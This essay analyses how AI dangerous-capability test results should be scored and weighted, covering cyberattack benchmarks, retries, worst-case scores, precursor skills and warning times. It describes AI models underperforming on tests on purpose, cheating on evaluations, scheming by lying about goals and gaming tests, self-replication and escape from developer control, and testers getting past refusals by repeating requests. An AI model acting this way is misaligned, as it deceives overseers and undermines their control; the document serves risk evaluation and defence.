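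In a hypothetical example, one risk has a 10% chance of killing 2 million people, another has a 5% chance of killing 2 billion, and both otherwise do negligible harm. The average severity is 1.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so the first ranks higher, even though its expected deaths are 200,000 and the second's are 100 million. Adding levels above a million deaths would reduce this error, but only estimating the harm itself would remove it.

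Company tiers such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" avoid the arithmetic faults because each category has its own threshold. But tiers are very coarse, so two models in the same tier can differ a good deal, much like software flaws with the same CVSS score. Outsiders also cannot recompute a tier from the many test results that developers publish, because developers usually decide whether a model has reached a threshold by judgement, not by a fixed formula.

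Specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins or genomes, need a separate ranking because a general test may miss them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an analysis that found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between how useful a tool's capabilities were for misuse and how easy the tool was to obtain.

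Rating capability and access separately is the right choice, for the same reason that CVSS-B should not be used as a measure of risk. Reporting only an average would have made a dangerous tool that few people can use look the same as a harmless one that anyone can download. But the ranking covers only about 5% of the tools in detail, and nearly as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. No biological attack is known to have used these tools, so nobody can check whether the tools classified as dangerous are the ones that matter.

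Chan and colleagues also describe a hierarchy of achievements, from predicting a protein's structure to designing a functional protein, producing a whole genome and creating a hazardous organism. This hierarchy is useful for describing progress, but it ranks achievements by technical difficulty rather than harm. A program developed to find new drugs could rank low, yet when researchers reversed its objective to favour toxicity, it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours.

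### What carries over to AI tests

Publishing the inputs is the easiest practice to copy. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the choices behind it, so a hospital can change one choice and recalculate the score. An AI developer could similarly publish each task score, the weights and the assumed number of users. A naming rule like FIRST's would also help readers see whether a score covers only what the model can do or also who can use it and which safeguards are in place.

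Some checks on experts are also easy to repeat. Wunder and colleagues asked people to rate the same flaws twice, and Mell and colleagues recalculated their results leaving out each of the twelve experts in turn. Dropping one expert barely changed the average gap, but the largest gap varied much more. An AI panel could run both checks on its risk weights within a year. Comparing pairs, as in CVSS version 4.0, could also work, but ten skills at four levels each make more than a million combinations. Somebody would have to decide which combinations to treat as equivalent, and that decision would set some of the weights before the experts compared any pairs.

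EPSS's main advantage is harder to copy. Attackers exploit thousands of flaws, so its developers could show that each version predicted better than the last. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists. Testers could fit a model to smaller events, such as thefts or break-ins that involve AI, and check its forecasts every few months. That would improve estimates of how often people attempt attacks and how often they succeed. But the model would probably underrate rare sabotage, as EPSS seems to for power grids, so estimates of the largest harms would still have to come from pathway models and expert judgement.

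AI capabilities also change faster than what these scores were designed to rate. CVSS base metrics describe constant properties of a flaw, whereas a model can gain abilities after release through better tools or further training. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

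A risk score for an AI model should therefore include a date, how much further training the testers tried, and which tools they tried. EPSS can update its forecasts every day because the calculation is automatic. Testing a model for dangerous skills takes much longer, so developers should decide in advance which changes, such as a new tool or the release of the model's weights, require a new test.

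## Should a score report average performance or the extremes?

A model that completes a hacking task in three runs out of ten usually gets a score of 30%. Testers can average over repeated attempts at one task, over many tasks, or over the harms that could follow, and each average leaves out something different. The success rate of a single attempt matters less when an attacker can try again. A model with a modest average across tasks may still complete the one that matters. If a rare disaster accounts for most of the expected harm, the typical outcome is a poor guide to the risk.

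### Repeated attempts at one task

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. The mean success rate of 1% therefore understates the risk from an attacker who needs only one success and loses little by failing.

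A model that usually fails can cost an attacker less per success than a more reliable one, if each attempt is cheap enough. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates the price of one full-length attempt at the institute's 32-step simulated attack. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models. If DeepSeek's model had a 1% chance of completing the attack, which is an invented figure, an attacker would need 100 attempts per success on average, at a total cost of $119. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at $85 an attempt would cost $142 per success.

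Retrying also weakens refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's shorter hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. If a model refused half of all requests at random, refusals would appear to halve the danger in an average score, but a user who asked three times would get an answer 87.5% of the time.

Attempts are often not independent, however. Suppose a model's attack always works on one network in 100 and never on the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on the same network still have a 1% chance of success. A criminal who will accept any victim can try 100 different networks and probably get into one. A saboteur who wants to shut down one particular power station gains nothing from trying again. Testers need the success rate on each task separately, because the pooled rate would also be 1% if every attempt had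 an independent 1% chance of success.

Defenders may also notice failures. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attacker for good, a 1% chance of success per attempt leads to eventual success only about 9% of the time, even if the attacker planned unlimited attempts. Failure may be even worse for an AI agent trying to escape its developer's control, since one detected attempt could lead the developer to shut it down. In such cases, the mean success rate is much closer to what matters.

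### Average progress and complete attacks

The same simulated attack shows how different summaries of performance on a long task can differ. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps, which end with control of the whole network. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

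| Model | Average steps reached (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Average steps are more informative than completed attacks for weaker models. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 complete the same number of attacks, but Opus 4.6 gets five steps further on average. However, an average of 16 steps could come from a model that always stalls halfway, or from one that finishes half the time and otherwise fails at the first step. Only the second model can take over a network. Counting completed attacks distinguishes the two, but leaves out harm along the way, such as data stolen before the final step.

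Completion counts are also noisy with only ten runs. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed six runs, up from three, but two sets of ten runs with the same true completion rate of 45% would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The improvement is probably real, because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. But Kimi K3's one success is weak evidence that it is more dangerous than Opus 4.6. Even reported counts for a single model can vary. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported two completions in ten for GPT-5.5, and AISI's later post gives three.

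Another option is to report the hardest task that a model has solved, but this works only while the test has harder tasks left. AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Neither the average nor the maximum on those tasks could show further improvement, but harder tests can. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that this was the largest gain on any of the three sets of tests Irregular ran.

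### The case for averages

METR set out the best case for averages in an example protocol for testing autonomous AI, published in 2024. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages together to get L. It then converts L into a task length in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

METR rejected using the maximum, or a small subset of tasks, because the result would be much noisier and a single memorised task could distort it. It also rejected a rule based on whether a model succeeds at least once. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, two testers who each ran it ten times would disagree about 48% of the time. A developer could also repeat the test until they got the result they wanted. An average over many tasks is harder to manipulate this way and better for following trends.

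METR's other argument is that most of its tasks are routine ones that a model must do reliably to acquire resources and become hard to shut down. The chances of success multiply along a chain, so a model that succeeds at each step 10% of the time will almost never complete dozens of them. Retrying individual steps can weaken this argument. At 50% per step, a model completes 24 steps in a row about once in 17 million attempts, but if it can tell when a step has failed and try it up to ten times, it completes the chain 98% of the time. At 10% per step, even ten tries at each leave almost no chance, so METR's conclusion holds for the case it describes.

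METR acknowledges that raising a success rate from 0% to 10% should count for more than raising it from 70% to 80%. For tasks like building a biological weapon, where one success among many attempts could be enough, METR suggests giving the model perhaps ten times the resources and letting it divide them among attempts. This is better than scoring whether the model succeeds "at least once", because it tests a realistic strategy directly and testers can still average the results.

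Averages can also hide an unusual pattern of skill. In one of METR's hypothetical examples, an agent completes 70% of day-long tasks and none of the longer ones, and scores 8.2 hours. Another completes 20% of month-long tasks but is less reliable on short ones, and scores 2.8 hours. METR says that testers should treat the second score as misleading. A report could avoid this by giving the success rate at each task length next to the overall score.

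Unusual behaviour can also distort averages. When METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating. They found cheating more often than in any other public model they had evaluated with the same software. Averaging over more runs does not help if the testers cannot agree on which runs count as successes.

### A dashboard with a worst-case setting

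*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lets readers choose between averages and extremes. Its dashboard, from September 2026, scores 18 models on the EU's four systemic risks, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Each model answers every test item in several altered forms, such as a paraphrase, a change of tone or a simulated workplace scenario. The average view uses all the altered forms. The worst-case view averages only the lowest score for each item.

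Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than average scores, and a smaller gap indicates a more consistent model. Suppose one model always fails the same 10% of items, while another has an independent 10% chance of failing each of five versions of every item. Both average 90, but their worst-case scores are 90 and 59. In the real results, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, about 72, but worst-case scores of 36 and 50.

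Even so, none of the 18 models moves more than two places in the ranking. The choice between average and worst-case performance matters much more for a fixed cutoff. If the required score were 60, 16 of the models would pass on average performance but only seven on worst-case performance.

The worst-case view is still an average over items, so one disastrous answer among more than a thousand barely affects it. An item's lowest score also depends on how many versions the testers try and how carefully they grade the answers. If a grader wrongly marked 2% of safe answers as harmful, the lowest of five scores would be wrong for about 10% of items. Some low scores may also come from a changed question. In a blind check of 96 altered prompts, the reviewer judged that 83% still tested the same harm as the original, but only two thirds of those about manipulation did.

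The larger problem is what the tests measure. The scores for weapons and hacking mostly record whether a model agrees to help with harmful requests. One test assigns criminal tasks without providing the tools to do them, so it can only measure willingness. The loss-of-control score comes from multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power or side with other AI systems against people, rather than from observing what an agent does. Several of the manipulation tests use questions about political leaders or historical events.

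The dashboard displays scores on the WMDP questions, which test hazardous knowledge, but leaves them out of its grades. Anthropic and Mistral both score 8.1 out of 100 on these questions, where a low score means that a company's models know a great deal. Yet Anthropic's overall weapons score is 85.7 and Mistral's is 9.4, because Anthropic's models refuse far more often. The difference in refusals is useful evidence about models behind a company's safeguards, but much weaker evidence about a stolen model whose new owner has trained the refusals away.

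The dashboard tries to bring capability back in with a slider that sets a weight w:

Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score and c is the model's result on a general index of AI ability. The combined score depends only on behaviour at w = 0 and only on general ability at w = 1. In an invented example, model G has s = 80 and c = 50, and model H has s = 50 and c = 10. G leads by 80 to 50 at w = 0, but H leads by 67 to 63 at w = 0.5.

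Letting readers move the weight is a good way to show that it is a judgement, but the formula is a poor guide to expected harm. A model that agrees to every harmful request has s = 0 and scores zero at every setting below w = 1, even if it is too weak to do anything. Multiplying willingness by ability would put that model near the safe end of the scale. The index is also general, so moving the slider does not separate a model skilled at hacking from one skilled at translation.

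### The spread of possible harm

Mean harm already accounts for extreme outcomes, as long as the analyst includes them in the calculation. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a deployment has a 99% chance of causing 1 unit of harm and a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units. The mean is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 101, and nearly all of it comes from the rare case. The 95th percentile, the level that harm stays at or below 95% of the time, is only 1, so a safety limit based on it would not account for the disaster.

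Expected shortfall is the average harm over the worst cases, for instance the worst 5%. In this example, those consist of the 1% chance of disaster and another 4% in which the harm is 1:

Expected shortfall = (0.01 × 10,000 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 ≈ 2,001

A different deployment that always caused 101 units of harm would have about the same mean but an expected shortfall of only 101. Someone who cares only about total expected harm should be indifferent between the two, but someone who thinks a society can recover from many small losses and not from one enormous loss should prefer the second, and the expected shortfall quantifies that preference.

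Using expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes, would also change risk weights. Suppose a disaster causes 10,000 units of harm. Improving one skill raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 1.1%, while improving another raises the ordinary harm from 1 unit to 11. Each adds about 10 units to the mean, so weighting by the mean would treat the skills equally. The first adds about 200 units to the expected shortfall and the second adds 8, so weighting by expected shortfall would give the first skill 25 times as much weight.

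The drawback of expected shortfall is that it depends on the part of the distribution people know least about. If the chance of disaster were 0.5% instead of 1%, the expected shortfall would halve, and so would the mean. A hundred observations would not be enough to tell which figure is right, because at 1% there is a 37% chance of seeing no disasters among them. The choice to average over the worst 5% also matters, since the average over the worst 1% would be 10,000. Weighting by expected harm from events above a stated size, such as 100,000 deaths, serves much the same purpose and is easier to explain.

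Averaging can also lose information within a single test. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, and measured how often each model complied separately from how useful its answers were when it did. Suppose one model complies 1% of the time with answers rated 90 for severity, and another complies 30% of the time with answers rated 3. Both average 0.9, but only the first ever gives a potential attacker something valuable. *FUSE* found that the models best at resisting misuse did not give less useful answers when they did comply. It also found that the AI judge rated answers about 18 points more severe than human experts did, on a 100-point scale, so the paper uses the judge's ratings only to rank models.

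### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

A developer may test a model a few thousand times and then release it to people who use it billions of times. If a behaviour never appears in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

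Testers can use their runs more efficiently with optstop, a tool AISI has released that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. But the measured rate of a rare behaviour looks stable at zero until the behaviour first occurs, so testers would need a stricter stopping rule for dangerous behaviours than for ordinary ones.

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to the behaviour. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt produces an unwanted response. If the response is a specific text, testers can calculate this probability directly from the model without waiting for the text to appear. The researchers found that the highest probabilities rise predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many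 prompts as they had tested.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Among 10,000 test prompts, one in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-100,000 chance, and one in 10,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Each time the chance rises tenfold, a tenth as many prompts reach it. If the pattern continues, one prompt in a million has at least a 1% chance, although the testers saw nothing close to that.

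The forecast depends on the pattern continuing and on real users writing prompts like those in the test. Attackers look for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random, and an attacker who found that one prompt in a million could send it 100 times and have a 63% chance of getting the instructions.

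## Which earlier skills give warning of later dangerous ones?

Risk weights depend on the harm that better scores would add now. A skill that cannot yet help anyone cause harm therefore gets a weight near zero, and a score built only from risk weights stays low until a model is already dangerous. Suppose four successive models score 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.6 on a test of a complete cyberattack, and 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 on a test of mapping an unfamiliar network. A safety rule based only on the complete-attack test, with a cutoff of 0.5, gives no warning before the fourth model, while the mapping scores reach 0.5 two models earlier.

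In this example, network mapping is a precursor, a less dangerous skill that tends to appear before a dangerous one. It does little damage by itself but deserves weight as a warning. Testers should report that weight separately from risk weights because it measures time to prepare, not harm. If the two were added together, a model that maps networks well but can do nothing else might look as dangerous as one that is starting to complete attacks.

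### Skills arranged by nearness to a red line

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, propose breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. They took the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how a fault could develop into an accident. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them. Pistillo and Stix would sort such skills into zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

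Their worked example is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the earliest zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can work out that other people oversee it, that its goals differ from theirs, and that it is less likely to succeed if they find out. In the last zones, its skills include lying about its goals under strong oversight and gaming tests undetected.

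Pistillo and Stix call the example illustrative and want a fuller network of links, so the order is a hypothesis about how models develop and could easily be wrong in places. For instance, training that rewards a model for passing checks might teach it to hide mistakes before it can explain who is checking.

Under the scheme, developers would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as their own tests found it, before releasing the model. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that companies could use precursors as finer triggers for the safeguards in their own frameworks. This would improve on a single high threshold, since a developer could start work on safeguards while the model was still some way below it.

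### Leading indicators

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a looser kind of warning called leading indicators. These are quick tests that developers run during training to see whether a model is departing from the pattern of earlier generations. An ordinary benchmark works if the new model won't get nearly everything right. A sharp jump in an area relevant to risk would lead to more thorough testing and perhaps tighter security for the rest of training. An unexpectedly low score may also need investigating, because the test setup could be faulty or the model could be underperforming on purpose.

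Unlike a precursor, a leading indicator does not have to be part of any dangerous skill, so it can show that something has changed without showing what. The Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how gains on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capabilities. Indicators are also of little use unless they are measured during training. Epoch AI's cyber index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, but only after the model existed.

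Some developers are exploring partial credit, which records progress on tasks that no model can finish. Results on AISI's 32-step simulated attack suggest that the warning this gives can be short. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got halfway on average, and Mythos Preview completed the whole attack two months later. Two months is very little time to improve a large company's defences.

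### What makes a good precursor

A skill is a good precursor if the dangerous skill requires it, models reliably gain it well before the dangerous skill, and testers can check for it with little effort.

If a dangerous skill requires an earlier one, a model that lacks the earlier skill cannot have the dangerous one, so failing a test of the earlier skill is reassuring. Passing shows much less, and it gives no warning if every current model would pass, as with a reading test.

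A model can also reach a dangerous outcome without using the skill that testers treat as a precursor. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and AISI meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the router's settings let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach the protected servers without that step. A tester who had chosen the first break-in as the precursor might have missed the danger. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that an attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, although each would fail a test of the whole set of skills.

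Earlier skills give no advance warning when a model gains them at the same time as the dangerous ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy on every attempt, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. Anyone waiting for a model that succeeded one time in ten would have seen the success rate jump from zero to 100% of completed runs. Testing snapshots of a model during training might reveal the steps in between, but only if its skills improve gradually.

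Building a new test can take much longer than running one. The Forum says automated comparisons take days, and checking a model for particular bottleneck skills takes a few days to a couple of weeks. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows to about 2.4 times as long in the five months needed to build such a test.

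A model could also hide a precursor skill by deliberately underperforming on tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that some models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models had done it without being told and found none, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search covered the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed underperformance that didn't show up in it. The early zones of the scheming example matter most because a model with the skills in the last zones could spoil the tests for those skills.

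### Calculating the warning time

For skills that testers measure by task length, a simple formula gives the warning time:

Warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous task length / current task length)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours, and the best model today can manage one-hour tasks. Getting from 1 to 32 takes five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the warning time is 20 months. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time for software tasks since 2024 is 89 days, which would shorten the warning time to about 15 months.

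Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so the last column of the table subtracts 24 months. The first two rows use AISI's estimates for hacking tasks, and the third uses AISI's reading of METR's software results.

| Doubling time | Time for five doublings | Left after 24 months of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 40 months | 16 months |
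| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 23.5 months | −0.5 months |
| 4.2 months (METR's data, read by AISI) | 21 months | −3 months |
| 4 months (round figure) | 20 months | −4 months |
| 89 days (METR, January 2026) | 15 months | −9 months |

Only the oldest estimate leaves enough time, so one response is to set the alarm earlier. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, two years is six doublings, and the alarm should go off when models can do half-hour tasks. If it doubles every 89 days, two years is about 8.2 doublings, and the alarm should go off at tasks of about six and a half minutes.

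Moving the alarm that far down the scale may gain less time than the formula suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models could go from six minutes to half an hour, about two doublings, in less time than the formula allows.

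The choice of success rate also affects when a warning comes. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index predicted that Mythos Preview could do 40.3-hour tasks half the time but only 5.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. Those lengths are 2.9 doublings apart, or nearly a year if task length doubles every four months. A warning based on 80% reliability would come too late if attackers can tolerate failing half the time.

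The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but progress may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If task lengths doubled every four months in the earlier period and the doubling sped up in proportion, five doublings would take about 10 months, or 7 to 15 months across METR's range.

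METR considers the estimate very uncertain, partly because the index it used, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the improvement. But it attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, warning times will shrink as models get closer to the red line, because better models speed up the work that produces their successors.

Defenders may get extra time after a leading model gains a skill, because developers can restrict who uses it. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the best models on hacking by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This extra time helps against criminals who need a model they can run themselves, but not against a developer's own agents, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

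### How the hacking trends held up

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but it was still a poor forecast, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

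AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or 23 months at the newer rate and 39 months at the older one. Yet Mythos Preview, released only about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Part of the gap may come from the small number of tasks, or from the starting point, since other models may already have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5. But a defender who had planned around either trend would still have been far too late.

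AISI's task set also stops at 12-hour tasks, only 1.4 doublings short of 32 hours. A tester who waited for models to reach the top of the set would have less than six months left at four months per doubling. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what a model could do with a higher limit. If the true task length were twice the measured one, the warning would be one doubling shorter.

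AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was no better. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and its chief executive had expected the test to last "a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts. Unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no planted route to the target, and the models devised new techniques as they went. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with nearly 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

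The result needs some qualification, because the models had their safeguards switched off and faced no human defenders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says it is not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But GPT-5.6 Sol was tested under the same conditions, so they do not explain the jump from one model to the next. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

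### Component tests for self-replication

The case for testing precursors is clearer for self-replication, because nobody wants to wait for a model to actually replicate itself. AISI's RepliBench tests some of the required skills separately, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

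Even after that rise, the best models struggled with the later stages, copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them, though they did well on the early ones, obtaining money and computing power. An average success rate of 60% therefore does not mean that a model could copy itself across the internet 60% of the time. If its success rates on four stages were 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 (invented figures), the average would be 60% but the chance of completing all four in a row would be about 7%. AISI's tasks are also simplified versions of real actions, and a real attempt would have to avoid detection throughout.

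The early stages are now of little use as warning signs, because once most models pass a stage, another pass gives no new warning. Weight for early warning should move to the stages where models are just beginning to succeed, which in 2025 were copying and keeping access.

AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025, and more recent hacking results suggest the figures are out of date. A model that can take control of a research network without help has many of the skills needed to keep access to someone else's machine, although Zero Energy did not ask any model to copy itself. An agent that can break into a company's servers also does not need to pass an identity check or pay for computing power, so a low score on those early stages of RepliBench would no longer be reassuring.

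### False alarms and missed warnings

Most of the errors in hacking were missed warnings, but forecasts about AI research may overstate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers and that real work is much messier. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that, between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks the company's AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

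METR's own results partly support him. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models lagged on work that requires judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

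Task length on checkable problems may therefore be a better precursor for hacking than for automated research. Like a benchmark task, a hack has a checkable result, such as getting the administrator's password, whereas a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking. For AI research, a test of judgement may come closer to the red line, but it would cost more, since METR needed its own researchers to grade the answers.

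The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the resources spent preparing compare with the harm of being unprepared. If preparing uses 10 units of resources and being unprepared when the dangerous skill arrives adds harm equivalent to 200 units (invented figures), preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the skill arrives is above 10/200, or 5%. An alarm that is wrong four times out of five would still be worth acting on, because the chance of the skill arriving would be 20%.

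The same reasoning helps testers decide how to combine precursors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous skill has a 10% chance of arriving in a given period. Two independent precursor tests each give a warning in 70% of cases where the skill arrives and a false alarm in 20% of cases where it doesn't.

| Rule | Warnings when the skill arrives | False alarms when it does not | Average net benefit |
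|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare if either test gives an alarm | 91% | 36% | 14.1 |
| Prepare only if both do | 49% | 4% | 9.0 |
| Always prepare | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |

Acting on either alarm is best here, even though it produces nine times as many false alarms as requiring both. Requiring both would be better only if preparing cost more than about 25 units. The calculation leaves out the damage that false alarms do to trust. If developers came to ignore half of all alarms, the benefit of acting on either would fall by half, to about 7, and requiring both would be better.

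Developers can protect that trust by responding in proportion to the strength of the signal. An early precursor or a jump in a leading indicator could trigger a week or two of closer testing, which is a small loss if the alarm is false. A precursor near the red line could trigger stronger security and limits on who can use the model. The exception is preparation that takes years, such as replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations, which has to begin on the early, unreliable signals. At the recent pace of progress in hacking, the later signals leave only months.

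## How should a skill be weighted when it both protects and harms?

Many skills with a high risk weight are dual use, meaning they can both protect and harm. A hospital preparing for AI-assisted attacks can use AI to look for flaws in its own systems, but the same skill helps the attackers. A model that designs proteins could contribute to a vaccine or a toxin, and faster research speeds up the development of both defences and weapons.

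Testers can count these effects in two ways. A skill's gross weight is the harm that a better score would enable. Its net weight subtracts the harm that the same improvement would avert:

Net weight = harm enabled − harm averted

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement in finding software flaws enables 10 units of harm a year and averts 8. The gross weight is 10 and the net weight is 2, but the net weight is right only once both attackers and defenders are using the skill. While attackers can use it and defenders have not yet applied it, the weight is 10. If defenders need three months to catch up, the average over the first year is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4. If defenders instead get the skill three months before attackers, the weight is −8 for those months and the average is −0.5, so the improvement makes the year slightly safer.

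Faster research can put defenders behind even if it helps both sides equally. Suppose a new weapon takes four years of research, while the defence against it takes two years of research and 18 months to roll out. The defence is ready six months before the weapon. If AI doubles the speed of all research but not of the rollout, the weapon takes two years and the defence two and a half, so the defence arrives six months late.

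The harm averted also has to be the same kind as the harm enabled. Anterola and colleagues expect AI to help defenders most against low-skill crime. If the 10 units of harm enabled came from attacks on power grids and the 8 units averted came from phishing, the weight for catastrophic risk would still be 10.

### Matching the weight to the decision

A skill's weight in a decision should be the change in expected harm that the decision would cause. The table applies this rule to the hypothetical skill, assuming that defenders avert 8 units of harm a year whether or not attackers have the skill.

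| Event or decision | Harm enabled | Harm averted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal an unreleased model | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The developer gives access to vetted defenders, and attackers get 5% of the benefit through leaks | 0.5 | 8 | −7.5 |
| The developer releases the model to everyone, and defenders need three months to apply it | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The developer releases the model to everyone, and defenders apply it at once | 10 | 8 | 2 |

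A developer deciding how well to guard a model's parameters against theft should use the gross weight, because a thief would get the skill without any safeguards and defenders would gain nothing. Gross weights are also better for deciding which skills to test and when to raise an alarm. If a skill had a net weight of −1, a model that improved at it would look safer, even though a stolen copy would be more dangerous.

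If a model is widely released, the skill should get its net weight, averaged over the time defenders need. A developer who lets anyone download the model should be more cautious, because nobody can withdraw it if defenders are slower than expected.

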